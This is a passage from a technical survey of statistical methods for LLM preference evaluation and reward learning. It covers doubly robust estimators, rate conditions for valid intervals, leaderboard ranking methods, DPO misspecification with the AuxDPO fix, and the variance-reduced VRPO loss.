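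where $O(\cdot)$ means at most a constant multiple of the quantity inside. The proof assumes that the importance ratios stay below a fixed limit under both the true and the fitted reference policy. It also assumes that the fitted models are independent of the records they are applied to, which an analyst can arrange with outside models or cross-fitting.

The leading term, $\mathrm{Var}(\psi^*)/n$, is the efficiency bound. The terms with a single error divided by $n$ are extra variance, and they become negligible relative to the bound if the fitted models improve as data accumulates. The product of the two squared errors is squared bias. This term alone has no $n$ in the denominator, so more comparisons reduce it only if they improve the fitted models.

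The efficiency bound has two sources. Write $h(X,y')$ for the new policy's chance of beating a particular response $y'$. Since the true residual averages to zero for any given pair,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\psi^*)=\mathrm{Var}\Big(\tfrac12\big[h(X,Y^{(1)})+h(X,Y^{(2)})\big]\Big)+\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\{w(Y^{(1)})-w(Y^{(2)})\big\}^2\,g^*(1-g^*)\Big].$$

Variation in prompts and opponents produces the first part of the variance, and disagreement among judges produces the second. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the parts are 0.0032 and 0.0591, so about 95 per cent of the variance comes from the judges. Collecting more unlabelled responses would therefore hardly help in that example, but collecting more labels would, especially on pairs whose importance ratios are far apart.

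This bound applies when the analyst has to learn the reference policy from the log. An analyst who has the policy itself can replace the two logged opponents with an average over many fresh samples from it. In the A/B example, this removes the 0.0032, a small improvement that requires no more human comparisons.

### The product condition

The standard error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, and the bias is at most a constant times the product of the two errors. For the bias to become negligible, the product has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$:

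$$\|\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1\|\;\|\hat g-g^*\|=o(n^{-1/2}).$$

If the two errors shrink like $n^{-a}$ and $n^{-b}$, valid confidence intervals require $a+b>\tfrac12$. For example, both errors can shrink slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$, or one can shrink like $n^{-0.4}$ and the other like $n^{-0.15}$. A plug-in estimator needs a much more accurate preference model, because its bias is generally as large as that model's error. At the $n^{-1/4}$ rate, halving an error takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for a correct model with a few parameters.

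Under this condition, and provided both errors go to zero, Xu and colleagues show that the mean squared error approaches the efficiency bound.

### Consistency, valid intervals and efficiency

A doubly robust estimator is consistent if one of its models is correct, but one correct model is not enough in general for valid confidence intervals or efficiency. Discussions of double robustness often confuse these three guarantees. A consistent estimator converges to the truth as the log grows. A valid 95 per cent interval contains the truth in about 95 per cent of repeated samples. An efficient estimator has the smallest variance the efficiency bound allows.

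*Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) shows why, for treatment effects, an estimate can converge to the truth while its confidence interval remains invalid. The paper splits the estimate's error into an average of random noise, which a standard interval accounts for, and a remainder equal to the average product of the two models' errors. If the preference model converges to a wrong answer, its error stays the same size, so the remainder shrinks only as fast as the error in the reference policy. Even with a correct reference model that has only a few parameters, that error shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/2}$, so the remainder stays about as large as the standard error at any sample size. If the reference policy comes from a flexible learner whose error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, the remainder grows relative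 to the standard error, and the ratio between them is ten times as large with a million records as with 100.

The mild version of this failure is easy to miss. In the A/B example, suppose the analyst fixes the preference model at 0.5 and uses a separate log of the same size to estimate how often the reference policy gives A. The resulting estimate is consistent, but noise in the estimated frequency adds about a fifth to its variance, which the usual standard error leaves out. Nominal 95 per cent intervals then contain the true value about 92 per cent of the time, however large the two logs are.

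When the exact reference policy is recorded, the remainder is zero, so a wrong preference model only reduces precision, provided its predictions are consistent when the two responses are swapped and it was fitted on other data. In the A/B example, the model that wrongly gives A a 90 per cent chance of beating B still produces valid intervals, but they are about 1.7 times as wide as necessary.

### How accurate the models must be with 10,000 comparisons

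Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.3 for the fitted importance ratios and 0.1 for the fitted preference probabilities, and $\psi$ has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.005. The product of the two root-mean-square errors is 0.03, six times the standard error. The worst possible bias is smaller, $0.03/\sqrt2$ or about 0.021, because the estimator uses both orders and the ratio errors of the two responses in a record are independent. The next table shows how this worst-case bias affects a nominal 95 per cent interval as the log grows if the fitted models stay the same.

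| Comparisons | Standard error | Bias in standard errors | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.4 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 1.3 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 4.2 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 13 | 0% |

Anyone who uses an off-the-shelf preference model runs a realistic risk that more data will narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Such models satisfy the independence assumption in Xu and colleagues' theorem, but their errors do not shrink as the log grows, so the product condition fails unless one of the models is exactly right.

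The rate condition also guarantees little at any particular sample size. At 10,000 comparisons, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1. If both errors equal 0.1, the worst-case bias is 1.4 standard errors, and at that bias the interval contains the truth 71 per cent of the time. To keep the worst-case bias below a tenth of a standard error, both errors would have to be about 0.027. The actual bias may be far smaller because errors in the two models can cancel across pairs, but a developer can't count on that.

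Measuring the preference model's error is harder than it looks. With one label per pair, the average of $(Z-\hat g)^2$ on held-out records mixes the model's mistakes with honest disagreement among judges. Two independent labels $Z$ and $Z'$ on the same pair separate them, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\hat g)(Z'-\hat g)\mid X,Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)}\big]=(g^*-\hat g)^2.$$

If judges are evenly split on most pairs, each product has a standard deviation of about 0.25. Distinguishing an error of 0.1 from zero at two standard errors then takes about 2,500 pairs with two labels each, and distinguishing an error of 0.027 takes about half a million. A developer can therefore detect a very inaccurate preference model with relatively few labels, but confirming that a model is accurate enough may take far more labels than the original log contains.

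Small errors in the fitted reference policy build up along a response, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. If the fitted policy is off by 2 per cent per token, independently, the probability of a 200-token response is typically off by about 28 per cent. An error of 0.3 in the ratios therefore corresponds to a very good model of the source. If the errors are all in the same direction, even 1 per cent per token makes the probability of the response wrong by a factor of about seven.

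### How fast reward models improve with data

Xu and colleagues assume that the errors shrink fast enough, as is usual in this literature, but they do not measure how fast they shrink for reward models in their experiments. Measuring this directly would require repeat labels at several sample sizes. The existing evidence is mostly theoretical and gives reasons for both pessimism and optimism.

A standard result about smooth functions is pessimistic. If a function has $s$ derivatives and takes $d$ inputs, the worst-case error of the best possible estimate shrinks like $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. Bonvini and colleagues note that estimates of two such functions meet the product condition if $s>d/2$. A reward that depends on 12 features of the text would therefore need more than six derivatives. If it has only two, the rate is $n^{-1/8}$, and halving the error takes 256 times as much data. With 100 features,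 it takes $2^{52}$ times as much.

Trained networks presumably do better than this because real rewards have simpler structure than the worst case. *Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses known results for functions built in stages from simpler ones. For such functions, a neural network's error depends on the hardest stage, not the total number of inputs. If each stage combines two inputs and has two derivatives, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, which is fast enough. Whether human judgements of text have this structure is an open empirical question.

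### When no method can beat the product

*The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation* (Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman, 2023) studies how much a better estimator can help. The statistician is given two fitted functions and knows nothing about the true functions except that they lie within some distance of the fits. An estimator is structure-agnostic if it relies only on this kind of information, without assuming that the functions are smooth or simple.

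One of their targets is the average covariance between treatment and outcome among similar patients. They prove that in the worst case every estimator has an error at least of the order of

$$n^{-1/2}+(\text{error in treatment model})\times(\text{error in outcome model}).$$

The ordinary orthogonal estimator, which multiplies each patient's treatment residual by the outcome residual and averages the results, already achieves this.

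A simplified version of the argument shows where the product comes from. Suppose patients fall into so many narrow types that hardly any two patients in the data share one. In one world, treatment and outcome are unrelated within each type, but half the types have above-average rates of both treatment and recovery, and the other half have below-average rates of both. In a second world, all types are alike, and treated patients of every type recover more often. With one patient per type, the two worlds produce data with the same distribution, so no calculation on the data can tell them apart. The target is zero in the first world and positive in the second, and the difference is the product of how far each type's treatment rate is from average and how far its recovery rate is from average.

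Seeing two patients of the same type would let us tell the worlds apart, because in the first world they would tend to be alike in both treatment and outcome. If the functions are smooth, patients with similar characteristics can serve a similar purpose, since they have nearly the same probabilities. Higher-order estimators compare the records of such patients to estimate the product of the two models' errors, then subtract it. The repeat labels described above work on the same principle. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that the advantage of higher-order estimators depends on knowing how smooth the functions are. Without that knowledge, a higher-order estimator is not guaranteed to have less bias than the ordinary one.

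Bonvini and colleagues extend the product limit to average treatment effects and then study how modest smoothness assumptions would improve it. They assume smoothness in certain regressions that take the fitted values as inputs, which is a much lower-dimensional requirement than having outcomes vary smoothly with every patient characteristic. The limit then falls from the product of the two models' errors to the smaller of their squares. Ignoring constants, errors of 0.3 and 0.02 would contribute 0.0004 instead of 0.006, while two errors of 0.1 would contribute 0.01 either way. The gain comes when one model is much more accurate than the other, and it allows valid intervals even when one model is wrong altogether. They also construct an estimator that reaches the improved limit under certain conditions.

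Gu and colleagues (2026) find a different way to improve on the product. They distinguish approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data because the model class does not contain the truth, from stochastic error, which comes from having finite data. They study the partial linear model, in which a treatment changes everyone's expected outcome by the same amount. When no available learner can estimate the treatment model consistently, the standard orthogonal estimator has an error that includes both of the outcome model's errors in full. Their estimator replaces the stochastic error with its square, and they prove that no method can do better in that situation.

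Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models*, settle the general case with two different learners. Let $a_O$ and $s_O$ be the approximation and stochastic errors of the outcome model, and $a_T$ and $s_T$ those of the treatment model. In place of the product $(a_O+s_O)(a_T+s_T)$, the best achievable contribution is of the order of

$$a_Oa_T+\min\big\{a_Ts_O+s_T^2,\;a_Os_T+s_O^2\big\}.$$

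Suppose the outcome class contains the truth and has a stochastic error of 0.02, while the treatment class is poor, with errors of 0.3 and 0.1. The product of the total errors is 0.02 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.008, while the formula gives 0.0004. But if both classes miss the truth, the product of their approximation errors, $a_Oa_T$, remains, and neither more data nor a better method removes it.

These results are compatible with those of Balakrishnan and colleagues, who assume the statistician has only the finished fits. Gu and colleagues and Hu and Simchi-Levi let the statistician use the learners themselves, for example by refitting them with the final target in mind. This changes how an analyst should tune the models. The best outcome model for prediction has approximation and stochastic errors of similar size. For estimating the target when the treatment model is too inaccurate to help, Gu and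 colleagues instead recommend a larger, noisier outcome model whose approximation error is about the square of its stochastic error.

These theorems don't cover total preference, but its bias has the same product form, so similar limits probably apply when the analyst has to model the reference policy. If the developer kept the reference policy, there is no error from modeling it and those limits no longer apply. Recording response probabilities therefore seems more useful than adopting a more sophisticated estimator.

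Sometimes the correction isn't worth making. Balakrishnan and colleagues show that for some targets the plug-in is the best choice when the fits are accurate to better than $n^{-1/2}$. A preference model trained on millions of outside comparisons might be that accurate relative to a log of 1,000. In the A/B example, the direct estimator with the right preference model has a standard error of 0.0018, compared with 0.0079 for the doubly robust one. The direct estimator's error falls below the efficiency bound because most of its information comes from outside the log. However, the log is too small to confirm that the outside model is accurate enough to rely on in this way.

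### Ranking a fixed set of models

A public leaderboard is a much easier setting. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, for instance, enter a prompt, see answers from two models and pick one. The treatment here is the pair of models, and 20 models form only 190 pairs, far fewer than the number of responses a language model can write. An operator who draws the pairs at random knows each pair's probability and can keep all of these probabilities well above zero.

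DMLRANK, the method in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, applies the orthogonal correction to this problem. For a prompt $X$ and models $j$ and $k$, let $\mu_{jk}(X)$ list the probabilities of each possible label, such as a win, a loss or a tie. Let $q_{jk}(X)$ be the probability that the operator collects a label for that pair, $D_{jk}$ record whether this happened, and $L_{jk}$ be the label. The analyst chooses a scoring rule $F$ that turns the label probabilities into one score per model. The target is the average of $F(\mu(X))$ over prompts, and the estimator is

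$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[F(\hat\mu(X_i))+\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{D_{i,jk}}{\hat q_{jk}(X_i)}\,J_{jk}(\hat\mu(X_i))\,\big\{L_{i,jk}-\hat\mu_{jk}(X_i)\big\}\Big],$$

where $J_{jk}$ is the derivative of $F$ with respect to that pair's probabilities. The division by $\hat q_{jk}$ gives rarely compared pairs more weight, and $J_{jk}$ converts an error in a preference probability into the error it causes in the scores.

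The paper covers three scoring rules. A model's Borda score is its average chance of beating another model. Bradley-Terry scores are the rewards whose differences best fit the log-odds of the preference probabilities, and they still make sense when no set of rewards fits exactly. Rank centrality is based on an imaginary user who keeps switching between models and is more likely to switch to a model that is more preferred. Each model's score is the long-run share of time the user spends with it.

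The choice of rule affects how accurate the preference model has to be. Besides the product condition, the theorem requires the square of the preference error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, because $F$ may be curved and the correction is linear. For example, suppose the true chance that one model beats another is 0.9, the fitted chance is 0.8, and the selection probabilities are known. For a Borda score, the correction adds exactly the missing 0.1. Bradley-Terry scores use log-odds, where the true value is 2.20 and the fitted value is 1.39. The slope at 0.8 is 6.25, so the correction adds 0.625 and reaches only 2.01. A bad preference model can therefore still bias Bradley-Terry scores when the selection probabilities are known, although it does not bias Borda scores.

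The researchers tested the method on synthetic data with wins, losses and ties, using boosted decision trees for the fitted models. The table shows how often nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true scores over 100 runs. The intervals are simultaneous, meaning they are meant to cover all the models' scores at once.

| Score | Estimator | 1,000 prompts | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
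| Borda | Plug-in | 17% | 20% | 15% |
| Borda | DMLRANK | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Bradley-Terry | Plug-in | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Bradley-Terry | DMLRANK | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | Plug-in | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| Rank centrality | DMLRANK | 91% | 95% | 95% |

As the number of prompts rose from 1,000 to 3,000, the plug-in error for Borda scores fell from 0.38 to 0.10, while DMLRANK's fell from 0.15 to 0.05. Plug-in coverage did not improve, however, so an analyst who checked only the accuracy of the scores would have missed the problem with the intervals.

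With 100 runs, the coverage figures are uncertain by five to nine percentage points, so 90 per cent is compatible with a valid interval and 85 per cent falls just short. Still, the Bradley-Terry intervals have the worst coverage of the corrected intervals at every sample size. A likely reason is that log-odds curve steeply near 0 and 1.

The researchers also compared the Bradley-Terry score described above with an estimator that assumes the Bradley-Terry model is true. When the model is true, this stricter estimator has a lower efficiency bound, and it was more accurate in simulations. It became less accurate than the other score as the researchers moved the data away from Bradley-Terry. Its correction matches the derivative of the scores only when Bradley-Terry holds. Otherwise, small errors in the preference model again have a first-order effect on the estimate, which the correction was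 meant to prevent. Nobody knows in advance how closely human choices follow Bradley-Terry, so the extra precision isn't worth the risk for a leaderboard.

On real Chatbot Arena data, with 32,980 prompts and 20 models, all three scoring rules gave rankings close to an earlier published one, though Bradley-Terry differed from it the most. The plug-in scores were near the corrected ones, but the plug-in intervals had almost no width. Coverage can't be checked on this data because no true ranking exists to compare against. The data is also sparse, with about 174 prompts per pair of models if spread evenly.

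DMLRANK can use predictions from a model judge, a language model that a developer asks to compare answers. The analyst adds the judge's prediction to the preference model's inputs. The preference model learns to rely on this prediction if the judge is good and should learn to disregard it otherwise. In simulations, better judges lowered the estimation error.

The same theory shows which pairs an operator should pay to label. The best plan favours pairs that people disagree on and that strongly affect the scores, and gives lower priority to expensive ones. In a simulation with a fixed budget, this plan had a lower average squared error than random labelling, by 8 per cent for Borda scores, 4 per cent for Bradley-Terry and 15 per cent for rank centrality. The confidence intervals for the two plans overlapped in every case.

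All of this assumes that, for a given prompt, whether a label is missing is independent of what the label would have been.

### Comparing models that people have not compared directly

A leaderboard may need to compare two models that no judge has seen side by side. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average difference in reward between two models on a chosen kind of prompt, such as medical questions. It assumes a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards vary with the prompt. If people have compared A with B and B with C, those comparisons contain information about how A compares with C. The method combines the corrections from every chain of comparisons linking the two models.

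To find the weights, they imagine a random walk from model to model that is more likely to follow links where a comparison is more informative, as measured by Fisher information. They prove that the resulting estimator reaches the efficiency bound if the fitted reward functions converge fast enough. Finding a weight for every pair would be slow with many models. They use an analogy with voltages in an electrical network to show that each weight is the difference between two numbers, one per model, so the analyst needs to estimate far fewer functions. The efficiency result depends on the Bradley-Terry model, so the warning from the DMLRANK simulations applies to it too.

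A newly released model may have no human comparisons. In *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use only model judges to estimate where people would rank such a model. They learn from older models how each judge differs from people. Each judge has a sensitivity, which is how strongly it reacts to a difference in human reward, and a bias that depends on features of the answers, such as length. Zhou and colleagues assume that both carry over to the new model.

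Their estimator reaches the efficiency bound. Doubling every human reward and halving every judge's sensitivity would leave the judges' choices unchanged, so only human comparisons can reveal the scale of human rewards. As a result, however many judge comparisons a developer collects, the variance of the new model's score cannot fall below a floor that depends on the number of human comparisons. In simulations with 1,000 human comparisons, raising the number of judge comparisons from 1,000 to 16,000 greatly reduced the judges' contribution to the variance but barely changed the human contribution. The floor disappears when two models are equally good, because the difference between their scores is then zero at any scale.

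In simulations that followed these assumptions, 95 per cent intervals contained the true score about as often as they should. Zhou and colleagues then tried the method on Chatbot Arena, treating each of 20 models in turn as new and hiding its human comparisons. The typical error was 0.182, compared with 0.287 for a method that treats judges' verdicts as human ones, and the intervals were half as wide on average. But the intervals contained the score based on human comparisons for only 14 of the 20 models, when valid 95 per cent intervals should do so for about 19.

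Some of those misses come from noise in the human scores, which the intervals do not include. Others may come from biases that the chosen features do not capture. In a further simulation, Zhou and colleagues left out a preference for response length, and the new model's rank shifted, though the estimated scores still put models in largely the right order.

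## Correcting the loss used to train a reward model

An analyst who estimates total preference can use the reference policy to correct a faulty preference model. A developer who trains a reward model has a harder problem, because the reward itself is the target, and tuning will move the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. More comparisons reduce the noise in a fitted reward, but they do not remove error caused by the form of the model.

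### What a wrong reward model converges to

As data accumulates, a misspecified model settles on the parameter values that fit the data best. Statisticians call these values the pseudo-true parameter. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, apply the idea to DPO. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so the rewards $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{anc}})$ that it can express form a limited set $\mathcal R$. If people compared $y$ with $y'$ on prompt $x$ a total of $n_{x,y,y'}$ times, DPO converges to

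$$\bar r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{x,y,y'}n_{x,y,y'}\;d\Big(g^*(x,y,y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big),$$

where $d$ is the KL divergence between two coin flips with those probabilities. The reason is that the expected loss on a pair equals this divergence plus a term for the judges' own randomness, which does not depend on $r$. If $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward, every divergence can be zero at once and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the fit must trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the counts set the terms of the trade.

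Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 2 (best), 1 (middle) and 0 (worst). The anchor gives each response a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the best response a weight of $e^{-\theta}$, the middle one $e^{\theta}$ and the worst 1. With $\alpha=\beta\theta$, it can express only rewards of $-\alpha$ for the best response, $\alpha$ for the middle one and 0 for the worst, plus a constant shared by all three. The next table shows what DPO learns from unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

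| Pairs that people compared | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only middle and worst | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle and worst ten times as often as each other pair | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| All pairs equally often | 0.43 | −0.43 | 0 |
| Only best and middle | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Only best and worst | 2 | −2 | 0 |

No value of $\alpha$ puts all three responses in the right order. When people mostly compare the middle response with the worst, DPO learns that the middle one is good, and the policy can make the middle response more likely only by making the best one less likely. In the top row with $\beta=1$, the probability of the best response falls from 0.33 to 0.09, and the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.85. Tuning has made the policy worse than the anchor, even though the labels are clean, the optimisation is perfect and the anchor covers every response well.

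The reversal occurs only when the counts are lopsided. If the two pairs that include the best response are equally common, more than about 65 per cent of the comparisons must be between the middle and worst responses. Two independent draws from the uniform anchor would produce all pairs equally often, and the best response would rank first. But the reversal appears if the log came from another model that writes the best response less than about 12 per cent of the time and the other two equally often. Developers who reuse public data, or who choose which pairs to label, can easily have counts this lopsided.

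Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, consider a policy with no such restriction and do not assume Bradley-Terry. If the chosen and rejected responses in a record are independent given the prompt, with distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, DPO converges to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{anc}}\,(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$. The independence assumption is strong, and it implies Bradley-Terry with a reward of $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. It suits datasets in which a developer takes the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. The learned reward then measures how much likelier the strong model was than the weak one to write a response, so it can reward habits of style that no judge prefers. In the paper's experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved the tuned model, while changing the rejected ones made little difference.

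The pseudo-true reward is the expressible reward that best fits the observed choices, but it may not be the one closest to the true reward. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* notes the same gap for methods that leave the link function unknown. Closing the gap would require a condition under which the loss rises in proportion to a reward's distance from the truth, and the paper leaves that theory open.

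### Giving DPO more freedom

The two-step method does better in the three-response example if its reward model can represent the true rewards. Reinforcement learning then maximises the true reward within the limited policy class, and for large $\beta$ it gives $\alpha=-0.5$ whichever pairs people compared. Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO to reach this solution without a separate reward model.

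AuxDPO adds an offset $\delta$ to the reward of each response during training. Left free, the offsets could explain every label by themselves, so the method restricts them to changes in reward that would not alter the policy chosen by reinforcement learning. For large $\beta$, that condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{anc}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{anc}}(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

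In the example, this forces the best and middle responses to have the same offset relative to the worst. Matching the true rewards then requires $-\alpha+\delta=2$ and $\alpha+\delta=1$, which gives $\delta=1.5$ and $\alpha=-0.5$. The fit is exact, so the comparison counts no longer affect it as long as the comparisons connect all three responses.

The theorem behind AuxDPO holds for unlimited data and a $\beta$ large enough to keep the policy close to the anchor. With finite data, there are two offsets per comparison and one constraint per trainable parameter. If the parameters outnumber the logged responses, as they usually do, generally only offsets of zero meet the constraints exactly, and with zero offsets the method is just DPO. For large models, AuxDPO therefore penalises violations of the constraints instead of forbidding them, and the outcome depends on the strength of the penalty.

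The researchers tested three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks, RewardBench 2, which contains chosen and rejected responses, and MMLU-Pro, which contains multiple-choice questions. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on a separate preference dataset, AuxDPO raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 32 per cent relative to the untuned model, and DPO raised it by 14 per cent. When the same model wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions, it got 39 per cent right after AuxDPO, 27 per cent after DPO and 25 per cent before tuning. AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it. That fits the explanation, since a policy with fewer adjustable parameters can represent fewer rewards.

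### Reducing variance with predicted comparisons

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), which keeps the usual reward model but changes its loss. Each prompt in a log normally comes with one labelled pair of responses, but a developer who has the reference policy can generate as many unlabelled pairs as needed. VRPO first trains a more flexible preference model $\hat g$, then uses it to predict labels for the generated pairs.

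Let $\ell_\theta(x,y,y',z)$ be the ordinary loss on a record, and let

$$\hat m_\theta(x,y,y')=\hat g(x,y,y')\,\ell_\theta(x,y,y',1)+\{1-\hat g(x,y,y')\}\,\ell_\theta(x,y,y',0)$$

be the loss that $\hat g$ predicts for a pair before anyone labels it. VRPO minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\underbrace{\ell_\theta(X_i,Y_i^{(1)},Y_i^{(2)},Z_i)}_{\text{actual loss}}-\underbrace{\hat m_\theta(X_i,Y_i^{(1)},Y_i^{(2)})}_{\text{predicted loss, logged pair}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\hat m_\theta(X_i,y,y')}_{\text{predicted loss, fresh pairs}}\Big].$$

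For a given prompt, the logged pair is drawn from the reference policy, so the predicted loss has the same average on logged pairs as on fresh pairs, and the two terms cancel in expectation. This holds for every $\theta$ and any $\hat g$, however inaccurate. The corrected loss therefore has the same expectation as the ordinary loss, and that expectation has the same minimizer.

Suppose that $\hat g$ is right but the developer's version of the reference policy is wrong. The actual and predicted losses on logged pairs then cancel on average, which leaves the loss on fresh pairs with correct preferences but the wrong frequencies. If the reward class contains the truth, the wrong frequencies do no harm, because the true reward minimises the expected loss on every pair. This is the double robustness theorem of Ye and colleagues, and it covers only correctly specified reward and preference models.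 It can't extend further because, with a limited class, changing the frequencies changes the answer, as the three-response table shows.

With a known reference policy, let $\hat\theta$ be the ordinary estimate, $\tilde\theta$ the VRPO estimate and $\bar\theta$ the pseudo-true parameter that both approach. Ye and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)-\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\theta)=\frac1n A^{-1}HA^{-1}+O\big(n^{-3/2}\big)+O\Big(\frac{\|\hat g-g^*\|_\infty^2}{n}\Big),$$

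where $A$ is the curvature of the expected loss at $\bar\theta$ and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest error on any pair. The formula omits factors that depend on the number of parameters and on $A$. The matrix $H$ measures how much the expected gradient of the loss varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt. It is never negative, so VRPO has the lower variance in large samples if the error in $\hat g$ goes to zero. If that error stays fixed, it shrinks no faster than the gain and can cancel it.

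When the reward model is correctly specified, the expected gradient is zero for every pair, so $H$ is zero and VRPO does not reduce variance. The theorem on double robustness requires a correctly specified reward model, so its conditions rule out any reduction in variance.

In the three-response example, VRPO reduces the variance slightly but does not correct the ranking. Suppose the log contains 1,000 independent pairs from the uniform reference policy, $\hat g$ is correct, and the developer can average over unlimited fresh pairs. VRPO then lowers the standard error of $\alpha$ from 0.058 to 0.053, a 15 per cent cut in variance. Both estimates still centre on −0.43, which wrongly ranks the middle response below the worst. With a million comparisons, both would centre on the same value with a standard error below 0.002.

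The theorem on regret has the same limit. Regret here is the shortfall in expected true reward compared with the best policy. Write $R(\bar\theta)$ for the regret at the pseudo-true parameter and $J$ for expected true reward. Apart from a constant factor on the variance term, Ye and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\tilde\theta)]=R(\bar\theta)+\mathrm{trace}\big\{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\theta)\,(-\nabla^2J(\bar\theta))\big\}+O(n^{-3/2}),$$

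and that the same formula holds for $\hat\theta$ with its own variance. Lower variance reduces the trace term, while $R(\bar\theta)$ is identical for both methods and doesn't shrink with more data. The proof also assumes that $\bar\theta$ earns the highest true reward in its class. The researchers call this restrictive, and it fails in the three-response example, where true reward keeps rising as $\theta$ falls below its pseudo-true value. Without the assumption, they compare upper bounds on regret, and a lower bound of that kind does not guarantee lower regret.

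### The tests of VRPO and their judge

Ye and colleagues ran their main test on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains human comparisons of assistant replies. They compared VRPO with nine baselines: DPO, seven related methods and a model trained only to imitate the replies. The only judge, the language model GPT-4o-mini, preferred VRPO's responses to those of the eight preference-tuned baselines 53 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the baseline and the sampling temperature.

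| Baseline | Share of VRPO responses preferred |
|---|---|
| Dr. DPO (built to resist mislabelled pairs) | 53–64% |
| DPO | 78–81% |
| DPO with a hinge loss | 81–84% |
| ORPO (needs no anchor) | 94–98% |

VRPO used the hinge loss here, but DPO with the hinge loss performed worse than ordinary DPO, so the choice of loss function doesn't explain the gain.

There is some reason to doubt the judge's verdicts. In one published sample, VRPO's answer falsely states that "Meta" is the Greek word for "metamorphosis", yet GPT-4o-mini preferred it for its explanatory context. GPT-4o-mini also preferred VRPO's output to the dataset's human-preferred replies about 95 per cent of the time, although the tuned model had only 1.5 billion parameters. Both results suggest that the judge favours longer, more elaborate answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a GPT-4 judge, VRPO beat the imitation-only model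 93.8 per cent of the time and Dr. DPO beat it 90.9 per cent of the time. After an adjustment for length, the figures were 93.0 and 92.2 per cent.

It is also doubtful that lower variance produced the gains. As described, VRPO approximates the average over fresh pairs by sampling a pair from the reference policy. If $\hat g$ is right, one fresh pair per prompt adds as much variance as the correction removes, and $k$ independent pairs preserve a share $1-1/k$ of the reduction. The added terms also probably did not cancel exactly, because the reference policy was a model trained to imitate the logged replies. VRPO may simply have benefited from extra training on responses from the model being tuned, with labels from a more flexible preference model.

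The other tests gave more modest results. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the available reference policy came from a filtered version of the data, VRPO won more than half its comparisons with DPO, but by a smaller margin than on dialogue. When the researchers used the corrected loss to train a separate reward model and then applied reinforcement learning, the resulting policies won 48 to 64 per cent of comparisons with one standard algorithm and 52 to 77 per cent with another.

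They also tested VRPO on film reviews with simulated Bradley-Terry labels, where they could measure true reward. Out of a maximum of 1, the policy scored about 0.95 when both models were correct, 0.8 to 0.95 when only one was, and below 0.8 when neither was. The wrong preference model reversed every probability, a much cruder error than a trained model would make.

### Why choices reveal little about strong preferences

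Even a correctly specified reward model learns slowly from pairs on which almost everyone agrees. Under Bradley-Terry, one comparison carries Fisher information $\sigma(u)\{1-\sigma(u)\}$ about a reward gap of $u$, which is 0.197 for a gap of 1 and about thirty times less, 0.0066, for a gap of 5. With a gap of 5, fewer than one judge in a hundred picks the worse response, so 100 labels will often be unanimous and provide little information about the size of the gap.

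Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, also use the time each judge took to decide. They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds. The evidence at time $s$ is $\rho s+B(s)$, where $B$ is random noise (a Brownian motion) and the drift $\rho$ is the first response's reward minus the second's. The person picks the first response if the evidence reaches $+1$ before $-1$, and the second otherwise. On average, people decide faster when the difference in reward is larger.

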